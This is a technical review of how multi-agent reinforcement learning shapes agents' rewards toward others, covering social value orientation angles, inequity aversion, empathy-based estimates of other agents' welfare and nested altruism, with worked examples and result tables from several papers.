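Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, train agent i on

u_i = r_i cos θ + r̄ sin θ,

where r̄ is the mean raw reward of the other agents. Dividing by cos θ gives r_i + r̄ tan θ, so for any angle between −90° and 90° this is raw mixing with an additive weight of tan θ, shared equally among the others. In a two-player game, 15° is a weight of 0.27, 45° a weight of 1 and 75° a weight of 3.73. The weight of two thirds that makes cooperation dominant in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an angle of about 34°.

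Their agents behaved much as the formula suggests. In versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, agents walked around a map gathering "cooperate" and "defect" tokens before they met. Agents at −15° and 0° gathered relatively more "defect" tokens, while agents at 60° and 75° gathered relatively more "cooperate" tokens. In a five-player game about eating mushrooms, some agents with low or negative angles even ate a kind that reduced their own reward by 0.1 and could destroy the food supply.

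McKee and colleagues use the angle as a target. They first measure how rewards are actually divided, by the observed angle θ_obs = arctan(r̄/r_i), and then train the agent on

u_i = r_i − κ |θ − θ_obs|,

where κ sets the strength of the penalty. Here the agent's own reward always keeps its full weight. Consider an agent with θ = 45° and two outcomes that differ only in what the others receive, taking κ as 0.1 per degree.

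| | Own reward | Others' mean | First formula | Observed angle | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome X | 4 | 4 | 5.7 | 45° | 4.0 |
| Outcome Y | 4 | 10 | 9.9 | 68° | 1.7 |

The first formula ranks Y higher, since the others gain 6 and the agent loses nothing. The second ranks X higher for any positive κ, because Y's angle exceeds the target. An agent trained on the second formula values others' gains only until the angle reaches the target, and beyond that it would score higher if the others earned less.

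The angle also does not depend on the size of the rewards. Five agents with a 45° target meet it exactly whether they collect one apple each or a hundred each. The penalty is bounded, because with non-negative rewards an agent with a 90° target can miss it by at most 90°. Once the agent has taken nearly everything, taking more adds to its own reward but hardly changes the penalty.

The two formulas are easy to confuse because Madhushani and colleagues also call θ a "target angle", although their formula has no penalty for missing it. In a third version, *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) adds a multiple of the first formula to the agent's own reward. With a multiple of 1, an angle of 45° means an additive weight of 0.41 instead of 1.

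### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues tested the target-angle formula in Cleanup and in HarvestPatch, where apples grow in separate patches. A picked apple can grow back only while other apples remain in its patch, so an agent that picks the last one destroys the patch for the rest of the episode. Cooperating in HarvestPatch therefore means leaving some apples unpicked, rather than doing work for the group as in Cleanup.

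Each population had 30 agents, and every episode drew five of them at random. In each game, 12 populations were uniform, with four at 0°, four at 45° and four at 90°. Another 80 were mixed, with agents' angles drawn from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between about 6° and 11°. Because agents get apples at different moments, the observed angle was calculated from smoothed rewards, in which recent apples still count for a while. The table gives the mean collective return after learning levelled off, with the standard deviation between populations in parentheses.

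| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 587.6 (101.7) | −9.9 (11.7) |
| Uniform, 45° | 665.9 (52.4) | 1.1 (2.1) |
| Uniform, 90° | 1552.7 (248.2) | 563.8 (235.2) |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553.4 (574.6) | −0.1 (5.7) |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 658.7 (107.1) | 2.0 (2.4) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764.1 (236.3) | 6.3 (7.1) |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 860.9 (121.5) | 318.5 (335.0) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1167.9 (232.6) | 1938.5 (560.6) |

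In Cleanup, the mixed populations with a mean of 75° collected more than three times as much as the uniform altruists, but in HarvestPatch the uniform altruists did better. Results varied widely between runs. For the mixed 60° populations in Cleanup, the standard deviation exceeded the mean, which suggests that some populations learned to keep the river clean and others never did.

McKee and colleagues credit diversity for the success of the mixed populations, but the experiment can't separate diversity from the average angle because they trained no uniform population at 75°. The table allows a direct comparison only at 45°, where mixing made almost no difference in Cleanup (6.3 against 1.1) and the gain in HarvestPatch was smaller than the variation between runs. Among the mixed populations, a wider spread of angles was associated with a slightly higher median return in HarvestPatch when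 the mean angle was high. The corresponding effect in Cleanup was not statistically significant, even though the mixed populations seemed to do so well there.

The failure of the 45° populations in Cleanup is less surprising under this formula than under the first. An agent that cleans while the others eat raises its observed angle above 45°, and the penalty then discourages it from cleaning.

In the mixed populations, agents' angles shaped their behaviour. McKee and colleagues followed one successful population in each game for 100 episodes. In Cleanup, agents with higher angles removed more waste and more often left for the river while apples were still in view. In HarvestPatch, they more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which stopped any one patch from being overrun. In both games, the agents behaved somewhat more selfishly than their target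 angles implied.

Madhushani and colleagues tested whether a selfish agent learns to deal with strangers better if it trains against partners with varied angles. On a scale where the best agent in each test scores 1 and the worst 0, varied partners raised its average from 0.856 to 0.876 in the Stag Hunt, but lowered it from 0.745 to 0.696 in Chicken and from 0.777 to 0.738 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Stag Hunt, the agent learned to hunt with hunters and forage with foragers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, its partners either always cooperated or always defected, and the best reply to both is to defect, so it never learned how to treat a partner that reciprocates.

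### Lazy agents

The uniform altruists earned high returns but shared them unevenly. McKee and colleagues measured equality on a scale from 0, where one agent receives everything, to 1, where all agents receive the same amount. The uniform altruists scored 0.29 in HarvestPatch and 0.41 in Cleanup, compared with 0.76 and 0.87 for the mixed 75° populations.

This was an unusual variant of the lazy agent problem, which usually means that some agents leave the work to the others. Most of the altruists cleaned or held back from eating, and made little effort to collect apples for themselves, while a few collected nearly everything. The group needed those few, because if every agent leaves the apples for someone else, nobody eats and the environment gives no reward. The cap on the penalty probably helped maintain this split. Agents that ate nothing met their 90° target exactly, and for agents that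 ate nearly everything, one more apple added almost nothing to the penalty.

Such specialists are a problem when groups change, because they kept to their roles whichever agents they met, and a random group may contain the wrong combination of roles. For example, if six of the 30 agents were eaters, about 30% of random groups of five would contain no eater.

In 2026, Mohamed and colleagues found the same kind of split in Cleanup with five agents that always played together. The most productive groups trained on their own reward plus a share of the others' mean, and collected about 1,530 apples per episode. The agent that ate the most took a third of the apples and did almost no cleaning. The two that earned the least did 96% of the cleaning, and one of them earned nothing. These agents had no target angle, so the penalty can't fully explain the split. A sum of rewards doesn't depend on who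 receives them, so if specialising produces more apples, agents trained on something close to the sum will specialise.

### Preferences about differences

Inequity aversion addresses the division directly. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain why people in experiments turn down unfair offers and punish free riders. With n players, agent i has the utility

u_i = r_i − [a/(n − 1)] Σ_j max(r_j − r_i, 0) − [b/(n − 1)] Σ_j max(r_i − r_j, 0).

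The first sum measures how far others are ahead of the agent, and the second how far the agent is ahead of them. The weight a is often called envy, and b is often called guilt.

The inequity-aversion formula is close to raw mixing. When the agent is ahead of everyone, it reduces to (1 − b) r_i + b r̄, which is a prosociality of b. When the agent is behind everyone, it becomes (1 + a) r_i − a r̄, which puts a negative weight on the others' rewards. An inequity-averse agent is therefore prosocial when ahead and competitive when behind, whereas an agent trained on the first SVO formula keeps the same weight throughout. Like a 45° target, inequity aversion ranks outcome X above outcome Y, but its penalty depends on the size of the gap between rewards. Multiplying both rewards by ten makes the penalty ten times as large and leaves the angle unchanged.

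Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted the formula to Markov games. Because players earn rewards at different times, the paper compares their running totals, e_t = d e_(t−1) + r_t, where a constant d below 1 makes older rewards fade. The strongest results came with a = 5 and b = 0.05. Even a weight as small as this b can have a large effect, because each reward stays in the running total for many steps. If d were 0.95, an apple worth 1 would add 20 to the running total, summed over time, and an agent that stayed ahead of the others would incur a total penalty of 0.05 × 20 = 1, which equals the apple's reward (ignoring discounting).

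The two kinds of aversion worked in different games. In Cleanup, groups of five agents averse to being ahead found solutions in which two of them regularly cleaned the river. Aversion to being behind did not help there. In Harvest, a game of restraint like HarvestPatch, aversion to being behind helped much more, and one such agent in a group of five was enough. It fined agents that took too many apples, so overharvesting was no longer worthwhile. The fines, though, used up much of the reward that the extra apples had brought in. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. They concluded that inequity aversion works as an early warning, because it immediately penalises behaviour whose real damage comes much later.

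They also found that agents averse to being ahead were easy to exploit, so most of a group had to share the preference. Mohamed and colleagues found a different weakness. The running totals count only past rewards, so an agent that has just eaten seems far ahead of one that is cleaning, although apples will soon grow for the cleaner too. Under a strong penalty for being ahead, their agents stopped eating. In a seven-player version of Harvest, inequity-averse groups ended with an average collective return of −1,935. The agents had almost stopped harvesting or were firing at one another, and each hit takes a total of 51 points from the pair.

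### Altruism and fairness in one formula

Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a weight on others with a preference for equal division. In the notation used so far, where α is the share for the other agent, their utility for two agents with non-negative returns is

U = [(1 − α) R_self^ρ + α R_other^ρ]^(1/ρ).

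R_self and R_other are the discounted rewards from the present step onwards, so past rewards don't affect the comparison. At ρ = 1 the formula is the same as raw mixing. As ρ falls, unequal outcomes lose value. With α = 0.7 and ρ = 0.2, the values used in Cleanup, and a total of 10 to divide, an equal split is worth 5 under either formula. If the other agent gets everything, raw mixing gives 7 and this formula gives 1.7.

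Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents for 50,000 episodes, with ten runs per method. They made Cleanup harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail. In the table, evenness of cleaning is 0 when one agent does all of it and 1 when both do the same amount.

| Training reward | Collective reward per episode | Equality of reward | Evenness of cleaning | Runs in which both agents cleaned |
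|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward | 120 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Mean of both rewards | 180 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0 of 10 |
| Inequity aversion | 140 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 2 of 10 |
| Altruism and fairness | 310 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 9 of 10 |

Agents trained on the mean reward cleaned almost as much in total as those with the combined preference, but one agent did all the cleaning and the other ate nearly all the apples. In the combined formula, a larger share for the partner led to more cleaning, until the share became extreme and equality fell sharply. Lowering ρ spread both the work and the apples more evenly and kept total cleaning about the same.

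Cleanup is a milder dilemma with two players, however. Even in the selfish pairs, one agent always ended up cleaning, which doesn't happen in selfish groups of five. With the normal cleaning beam, both agents cleaned in only six of ten runs. The combined preference also collected the most in Harvest, 0.72 per step against 0.58 for the mean reward and 0.43 for inequity aversion, but that comparison used a single random seed. Fairness contributed little in Harvest, where every method already divided the apples roughly evenly.

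### People, pedestrians and cars

SVO is also useful when agents interact with people, since the same scale can describe both. In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with trained agents. In this game, a player earns 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. Agents at 0° took every coin they could, while agents at 45° learned to leave the other player's coins alone. People rated the 45° agents as much warmer. In one of the three experiments, participants could play the next round alone or with the same agent, and they chose the agent more often when they had rated it as warmer. Their ratings of warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores did. Some participants admitted that they took advantage of the generous agents and felt bad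 about it.

In traffic, two altruists can delay each other by both giving way. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. The first to cross earns a bonus, players lose points for changing speed, and both receive a heavy penalty for a collision. The researchers calculated each player's SVO angle moment by moment in 3,456 of these encounters. In the smoothest encounters, the two angles soon added up to about 90°, with one player going ahead and the other giving way. The sum stayed below 90° in encounters that ended in a collision, and it exceeds 90° when both players hold back.

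These angles describe behaviour more than preference. The formulas estimate a player's "reward" from its speed and the distance it has covered. The distances cancel out when the two angles are added. The sum is exactly 90° when one player is as far above the usual speed as the other is below it, after adjusting for the different speeds of cars and pedestrians. A player that slows down because of a bad starting position therefore looks altruistic.

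The researchers then added the principle of complementary angles to a language model's instructions, along with two others, making the outcome predictable and respecting whichever side has the advantage. Small networks trained to imitate the model played against 24 new participants. The combined score of network and human was nearly four times as high as with plain instructions, and 43% higher than that of two humans. These gains can't all be attributed to SVO, but in tests on recorded encounters, adding the principle of complementary angles by itself significantly reduced the estimated collision risk.

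Other traffic models use the angle to represent different kinds of driver. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* weights a driver's own delay by cos θ and the delay that one more vehicle adds to traffic as a whole by sin θ. The second quantity includes the driver's own delay, so a driver at 45° counts that delay twice. The angle therefore again has a different meaning than in the first SVO formula.

*SocialDriveGen* (2025), a system that generates traffic scenarios, replaces the single angle with two separate dimensions because an angle cannot distinguish a selfish driver from a reckless one, who cares little about anyone's safety, including their own. This objection is sound, since an angle sets the ratio between two concerns but not their strength. *SocialDriveGen* also notes that drivers generally cannot observe where another driver is trying to go, so they can only care about what they can infer,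 such as the other driver's safety and comfort.

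## Empathy as an estimate of how another agent is faring

Every formula so far assumes that the other agents' rewards are known. They are available in a simulation, where one program calculates every agent's reward, but a robot that shares a room with a person, or with another company's robot, cannot observe the other's reward. It must estimate how well the other is doing from what the other does and what happens to it. Researchers often describe this as empathy. The estimate then replaces the other agent's raw reward in the weighted sum.

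### Knowing another agent's state and caring about it

Psychologists divide empathy into several parts. Cognitive empathy is knowing or inferring another's state. Affective empathy is sharing that state, such as feeling distressed when someone else is. Motivational empathy, or empathic concern, is the wish to improve it. In a learning agent, affective and motivational empathy are usually the same term in the training reward, one that depends on the other's state. Cognitive empathy only gives the agent more information to act on.

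*Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (Albarracin, Pae and colleagues, 2026) varies the two separately in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each agent predicts its partner's next move from the history of play. It then mixes its own and its partner's expected payoffs with prosociality λ, reading the partner's raw reward from a known table. When the agents had the same λ, both cooperated in half of the rounds at about λ = 0.4 and in more than 80% by λ = 0.5. This fits the earlier calculation, in which cooperation becomes dominant at λ = 0.4.

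At λ = 0, a better model of the partner made almost no difference, and the agents kept defecting. This was inevitable for agents that look only one round ahead, because defecting gives them a higher reward whatever the partner does. But planning several rounds ahead strongly increased cooperation with a partner playing tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move. Prediction can therefore matter when cooperating now changes what the partner does later.

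Predicting the partner also did not protect an agent with a fixed weight from exploitation. When an agent with λ = 0.6 met one with λ = 0, it cooperated while its partner defected, and fell behind by 5 points a round.

### Homeostatic coupling

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, calculate rewards from the state of an agent's body. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as energy, around a set point. An agent's drive, D, measures how far it is from its set point, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one step to the next:

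r_(t+1) = β(D_t − D_(t+1)),

where β is a positive constant. Eating when hungry brings a reward, and becoming hungry again brings an equal loss. With no discounting, these gains and losses would cancel over an episode, as potential-based shaping terms do. With a discount factor below 1, the return of an agent that is never cut off is β times

D_0 − (1 − γ)(D_1 + γD_2 + γ²D_3 + …),

so the agent does best by keeping its drive low for as much of the time as possible.

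The simplest task imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys pass food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food, and the other, the Partner, has none and takes no actions. Each agent's energy is either high or low. If it is high, it drops to low with probability 0.1 at every step, then stays low until the agent eats. The Possessor can eat, which restores its own energy, or pass food, which restores the Partner's. The drive is 0.05 at high energy and 3.00 at low energy. An episode ends after 2,000 steps, or earlier if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps in a row.

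To couple the agents, Yoshida and Man change the Possessor's drive to

D = D_possessor + 0.5 D_partner.

If the Possessor's energy is high and the Partner's is low, passing food now reduces D by about 1.5, with a 10% risk that the Possessor's own energy drops. Agents were trained 20 times in each of four conditions.

| Condition | Possessor observes the Partner's energy | Partner's drive affects the reward | Learned behaviour |
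|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | No | Rarely passes food |
| Cognitive | Yes | No | Rarely passes food |
| Affective | No | Yes | Passes food often, hungry or not |
| Full | Yes | Yes | Passes food mainly when the Partner is hungry |

Observation without coupling produced no helping. With coupling alone, the Possessor helped, but wastefully, because it could not tell when the Partner needed food.

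The failure of the cognitive condition follows almost directly from the design, since Yoshida and Man show that eating is always the best action for the Possessor's own drive. It also depends on the reward, which the Possessor earns for reducing its drive and not for staying alive. The Possessor therefore loses nothing when the Partner starves and the episode ends. If each step of survival earned a reward, even a selfish Possessor would have a reason to feed its Partner.

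Two further tasks add movement and make energy continuous, with a set point of 0 and a drive equal to the energy squared. Food raises energy by 0.1. In a corridor of five cells, the Possessor must carry food from the right-hand end to the Partner at the left. In an open field, both agents can move, gather food and share it, but an agent whose energy falls below −0.7 can't move until the other feeds it. Accidents also disable each agent with probability 0.0005 per step. In both tasks, agents helped only when their drives were coupled.

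The open field is the more informative test, because a selfish agent might have learned to rescue a partner that could later rescue it. This was unlikely, however, because an agent has an accident about once in 2,000 steps, and with a discount factor of 0.99, being rescued in return even 1,000 steps later has almost no value.

The coupling weights the partner's bodily state. Because reward is proportional to the change in drive, adding half the partner's drive is the same as adding half the reward that the partner's body generates. Homeostatic coupling is therefore raw mixing with an additive weight of 0.5. The squared drive also makes food count for more when the need is greater. Raising a partner's energy from −0.8 to −0.7 reduces its drive by 0.15, but raising it from −0.2 to −0.1 reduces the drive by only 0.03.

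### Reading a partner's expressions

So far, the Possessor has either observed the Partner's energy directly or received a reward that depends on it. *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (Yoshida and Man, 2024) studies only these two cases. The 2025 paper replaces this access with an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed, randomly generated network computes from the agent's energy. Both agents have the same network, much as animals of one species share facial expressions.

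The Possessor has access to its own energy and expression, so it can train a decoder to infer energy from expression. It then applies the decoder to the Partner's expression, estimates the Partner's drive and adds half of that estimate to its own drive. The table shows how many steps both agents survived in the corridor, with 95% confidence intervals. In the cognitive and full conditions, the Possessor also received either the Partner's expression or the decoded energy as an observation.

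| Decoder and observation | Cognitive | Affective | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, sees the expression | 356 ± 29 | 2,147 ± 558 | 2,625 ± 499 |
| Trained, sees the decoded energy | 342 ± 36 | | 2,812 ± 368 |
| Untrained, sees the expression | 368 ± 31 | 1,628 ± 795 | 1,125 ± 802 |
| Untrained, sees the decoded energy | 295 ± 26 | | 1,182 ± 791 |

(The affective condition has only one figure for each decoder because the Possessor observes neither.) Energy falls by 0.003 per step in this task, and an episode ends when either agent's energy leaves the range from −1 to 1. An agent that starts at the set point and never eats therefore lasts 333 steps. The cognitive pairs lasted about as long, so their Partners apparently starved as if they had been alone.

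Training the decoder more than doubled survival in the full condition, but in the affective condition the intervals overlap widely. Even a random decoder led to a good deal of feeding, which Yoshida and Man did not expect and can't fully explain. A random decoder's output still changes with the Partner's energy, so in some runs feeding the Partner may have reduced the estimated drive by chance.

### Judging another agent's position by one's own experience

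An agent can also skip the other's internal state and ask how good it would be to stand where the other stands. Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, build this on a Q-function, a learned estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking action a in state s. After each move, the agent constructs an imaginary state s̃ in which it and the other have swapped places, and trains a second Q-function towards

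(1 − α)[r + γ max Q(s′, a)] + α γ max Q(s̃, a),

where s′ is the actual next state and each maximum is over the agent's possible actions. The agent then chooses its actions with the second function. The quantity that gets the weight α is the agent's own valuation of the other's position, so the method needs no information about the other's rewards.

In one test, a robot earned 1 point for every step it survived in a room with a cat, and either could harm the other in a collision. More empathic robots harmed the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and survived for fewer steps, because harming the cat would have removed the only danger in the room. In the other test, a robot and a person collected batteries, the first worth 1 point to its collector, the second 0.9, and so on. The division was most equal at α = 0.5, and at α = 0.75 the robot took fewer batteries than the person.

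A Q-function also values a position as if whoever occupies it will act as well as the agent itself. The person in the battery test moved at random, so the robot probably overestimated what the person would gain from the batteries it left behind.

Mohamed and colleagues avoid part of this problem by estimating the reward for one step at a time. Agent i trains a model f_i to predict its own reward from a transition, which consists of what it observed (o), what it did (a) and what it observed next (o′). It then applies the same model to agent j's transition:

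r̂_ij = f_i(o_j, a_j, o_j′).

The result is the reward i would have received in j's place. This self-referenced reward replaces r_j in a standard social term, such as the others' average or inequity aversion. The model also works on j's observations because each observation is centred on the observing agent, so an apple one step ahead looks the same to every agent. During training, the agents need one another's observations and actions, which strangers might not share either. After training, each agent acts only on its own observations.

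An agent can recognise only rewards that it has received itself. One that did nothing but clean would soon forget what eating an apple looks like, so each agent keeps up to 2,048 of its own rewarded transitions for further training. In the five-agent Escape Room, where three agents must pull the lever at once before anyone can earn 10 points at the door, the agents may never discover that the door is worth anything. A "look-ahead" can get them started by adding the return that i would expect from j's next position. (That expectation comes from i's shaped reward, so it already includes care for others and can feed back on itself.)

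Agent i can include the estimates in its training reward, or use them to adjust each learning step directly, giving an action more credit when the others then fare better than i expected. The table gives average results from eight runs. Commons Harvest is the seven-agent game of restraint described earlier as Harvest.

| Social term and source of others' rewards | Escape Room, group | Cleanup, group | Cleanup, poorest agent | Harvest, group | Harvest, poorest agent |
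|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 | 248 | 5 | 211 | 28 |
| Others' average, true | 17.0 | 1,530 | 0 | 657 | 1 |
| Others' average, estimated, in the reward | 0.0 | 1,512 | 0 | −1,604 | −522 |
| Others' average, estimated, in the learning step | 15.7 | 1,286 | 83 | 416 | 9 |
| Inequity aversion, true | 17.0 | 964 | 96 | −1,935 | −771 |
| Inequity aversion, estimated, with look-ahead | 17.0 | 1,353 | 252 | 271 | 0 |

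In Escape Room and Cleanup, agents that estimated one another's rewards could do about as well as agents that observed those rewards. The estimates seem to have been accurate. Even when inequity-averse agents saw only the 15 by 15 cells around them, their estimates had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with the true rewards.

In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents did better with estimates than with true rewards, but this doesn't show that estimates are better, because only the agents with estimates had the look-ahead, which doubled their total. They shared the apples and the cleaning almost evenly, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent with true rewards. With three agents, estimates did worse than true rewards, scoring 664 to 820. The look-ahead was also unreliable. When agents saw only their surroundings, the same method collected no apples, and adding the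 look-ahead to agents with true rewards had the same effect.

In Commons Harvest, true rewards produced more. Mohamed and colleagues say the estimates were weakest there, partly because the penalty of 50 for being hit by a beam dominated what the reward model learned. The true-reward group's advantage went almost entirely to one agent, which collected about 560 of the 657 apples. (The large negative averages, a result of beam fights, vary by thousands between runs.)

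Without further help, the same three agents pulled the lever in Escape Room every time. To make the agents share this task, Mohamed and colleagues gave each one a running record of everyone's estimated returns over many episodes, and reduced the reward for gains made by an agent that had been ahead. In inequity-averse groups of five, every agent then escaped in at least a quarter of the episodes, and the worst-off agent gained 1.3 points per episode instead of losing 1. The group's return fell to about 13 because the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. They pulled the lever as if each were choosing independently, and exactly three pulled it on the first step only 18% of the time.

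### Weights from helpfulness and from guilt

The methods described so far estimate the other agent's welfare and give it a fixed weight. *Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (Kong, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the weight depend on how the other agent behaves. Its agent, LASE, gives each other agent a share of its own raw reward. To set agent j's share, LASE takes the return it expects after j's actual action and subtracts the average return it would expect over the actions it predicted j might take. It divides this difference by the gap in expected return between j's most and least helpful actions, and by the number of other agents. If the result is negative, j's share is zero.

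Suppose that, in a two-player game, LASE expects a return of 8 if its partner cooperates and 2 if it defects. If LASE considers both equally likely, its average expected return is 5, and a partner that cooperates receives (8 − 5)/6, or half, of LASE's reward. If LASE is 90% sure of cooperation, the average is 7.4 and the partner receives a tenth. The share shrinks as cooperation becomes more predictable, so a partner that LASE can predict perfectly would receive nothing, however helpful it was.

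LASE takes the other agent's perspective by converting its own observation into a guess at what the other sees, but it uses this guess only to predict actions. It weights its own reward by how much the other helps it, without considering the other's needs. This protects it from exploitation. In a version of Cleanup with three partners following fixed rules, it gave more to one that always cleaned than to one that always tried to eat. When it joined three selfish learners, its gifts induced one of them to clean. An agent trained on the group's total reward ended up doing all the cleaning itself and earned nothing.

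With four LASE agents in Cleanup, equality of reward was 0.80, compared with 0.50 for agents trained on the group's total reward. The 0.80 probably includes gifts between agents, because in the run that Kong and colleagues show in detail, one agent did all the cleaning and received nothing from the environment. When one of four agents has zero reward, equality can't exceed 0.75.

Another approach estimates the weight from human data. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, use data from 40 people who chose between a safe payoff and a lottery, sometimes for both themselves and a partner. When the partner lost, participants' happiness fell more if they had made the choice themselves than if the partner had made it. Mehta and Shah use the difference, 1.118, as a guilt weight. In their simulation, the agent that chooses the lottery receives its own payoff minus this weight times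 the amount by which the partner's payoff falls below the lottery's average.

The weight therefore applies to the partner's raw reward, but only when that reward is disappointing and the agent is responsible. Suppose the lottery pays 0 or 30 with equal probability. The partner's shortfall is 15 half the time, so the average penalty is about 8.4 points, and the lottery is worth choosing only if the safe payoff is below 6.6. Raw mixing would also include the partner's windfalls and impose no such penalty.

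The trained agents chose the safe option 45.9% of the time, close to the 48.4% observed in people. They chose it 39.8% of the time with a weight of 1, and 10.1% with no guilt. The match is weak evidence for the calibration. The weight has a standard error of 7.39 and a p-value of 0.44, so the data are compatible with anything from strong guilt to strong pleasure at a partner's loss. The weight also measures points on a happiness scale, and there is no clear reason why the same number should apply to lottery winnings. Each weight had only one training run.

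### When the other agent's needs differ

Using one's own experience to judge another's welfare is a form of projection, and it fails when the two want different things. Bussmann and colleagues give the example of a robot that is rewarded for plugging itself into a wall socket, which would not benefit a cat. They call their method a version of the golden rule, which is to treat others as one would like to be treated. Another agent may instead need the platinum rule, which is to treat others as they would like to be treated. How prone each method is to this error depends on what it weights.

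| Method | What gets the weight | What happens if the other's needs differ |
|---|---|---|
| Albarracin and colleagues | The partner's payoff, from a known table | No error if the table is right |
| Yoshida and Man, direct access | The partner's drive, from its actual energy | No error if its set point is known |
| Yoshida and Man, decoder | The partner's drive, inferred from its expression | Error if its expressions or set point differ |
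| Bussmann and colleagues | The agent's own valuation of the other's position | Error if rewards or abilities differ |
| Mohamed and colleagues | The agent's own reward for the other's transition | Error if rewards differ |
| Kong and colleagues | The agent's own reward, shared according to help received | No effect, since needs are ignored |
| Mehta and Shah | The partner's shortfall in payoff | Error if payoff isn't what the partner wants |

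Projection can lead a helper to do harm, as a small change to the homeostatic agents shows. Suppose the Partner's set point is −0.5 instead of 0, because it has a smaller body and needs less energy, and that its energy is now −0.4. Its actual drive is 0.1², or 0.01. A helper that assumes a set point of 0 calculates a drive of 0.16.

One portion of food raises the Partner's energy to −0.3. The helper estimates that the Partner's drive has fallen from 0.16 to 0.09, but it has actually risen from 0.01 to 0.04. With the coupling of 0.5 and the β of 100 used in the corridor, the helper earns a training reward of 3.5 for an action that lowers the Partner's reward by 3. If it keeps feeding until the Partner's energy reaches 0, the Partner's drive rises to 0.25, 25 times its starting level. A larger weight would only strengthen the incentive to overfeed. More practice wouldn't help, because nothing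 in the helper's training reward would reveal the mistake.

Mohamed and colleagues tested a milder mismatch in Cleanup, where two of the five agents valued an apple at 2 instead of 1. Agents with self-referenced rewards valued every apple by their own standard, but they still divided the returns more evenly than agents that observed the true rewards. Their poorest agent earned 101, compared with 1 for agents that observed the true rewards, when the social term was the others' average reward. With inequity aversion, it earned 224 compared with 117.

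This result offers limited reassurance because the agents disagreed only about how good an apple is, so giving another agent an apple was never a mistake. The agents that observed the true rewards didn't use the difference either. In every group, the two agents that valued apples more ate about as many as the rest, so self-reference lost no information that any group was using. Mohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't show whether projection would mislead an agent that would otherwise respond to others' values. People also tend to make this error by assuming that others share their preferences.

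Bussmann and colleagues suggest several remedies. An agent could project only the rewards that most others are likely to share, such as those for avoiding physical damage, and leave out those specific to its own task. It could consider only negative rewards, assuming that agents agree more about harms than about benefits. Or the other agent could signal when something has gone badly for it, which would at least expose the overfeeding.

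A more general solution is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its behaviour. If the Partner could choose when to eat and stopped at −0.5, the helper could learn its set point. *Artificial Empathy* (2026) points out that the method normally requires records of what the other agent observed and did, which limits it to settings with plenty of data and clearly identifiable behaviour. It must also assume something about how the agent makes decisions, because a clumsy agent may fail to get what it wants. Bussmann et al. and Mohamed et al. therefore both propose a combination, in which an agent first projects its own values onto a stranger and then corrects this estimate as it observes the stranger's behaviour. Even this would fail in the food-sharing task, because the Partner takes no actions from which the helper could infer what it wants.

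## Caring about rewards that already include care

The methods in the previous section estimate another agent's energy, payoff or position. If a designer has given that agent a social term, its training reward also depends on how well the agents it cares about are doing. Nested mixing weights this whole reward, u_j, instead of r_j.

### The case for nesting

Suppose a nursing robot, B, gets no reward from its environment and is trained entirely on the welfare of a patient, C. A second robot, A, could hold a door open for B, which would lower A's own reward by 1 but raise C's welfare by 4 because B could work faster. Under raw mixing, A has no reason to do this, however large its weight on B, because B's raw reward is always zero. Under nested mixing with a weight of 0.5 on B, A gains 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1. A needs no separate weight on C, and if B moves to another patient, A will help with that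 patient too. A would also take on any negative weight that B places on another agent's welfare.

Economists distinguish paternalistic altruists, who have preferences about what others get regardless of what those others want, from non-paternalistic altruists, who go by what the others want. In *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, Simon, Saari and Keller (2020) describe two forms of altruism and call both non-paternalistic. Specific altruism, like raw mixing, counts only the value that others get from their own outcomes. General altruism, like nested mixing, counts their overall well-being, including any pleasure they take in other people's well-being. Simon and colleagues consider the general form truer to the non-paternalistic idea because it doesn't restrict where another person's well-being may come from. They add that people may find it more natural to say how much a friend's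 overall well-being matters to them than how much one part of it does.

### Double counting

Bell and Keeney (2009), in *Altruistic Utility Functions for Joint Decisions*, warn that people who make decisions together can confuse their personal utility with their altruistic utility. When one partner in a couple says that a restaurant would be lovely, the answer may already include the other's pleasure, which the other may then count again. According to Simon and colleagues, Bell and Keeney conclude that an altruist should count only personal utility.

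Part of their worry is that the calculation never ends. If she enjoys her dinner, he is happier, which makes her happier, and so on. Simon and colleagues answer this by solving for both people's values at once, much as a game theorist can find a Nash equilibrium without following every reply to every reply. (Whether the solution makes sense depends on the size of the weights.)

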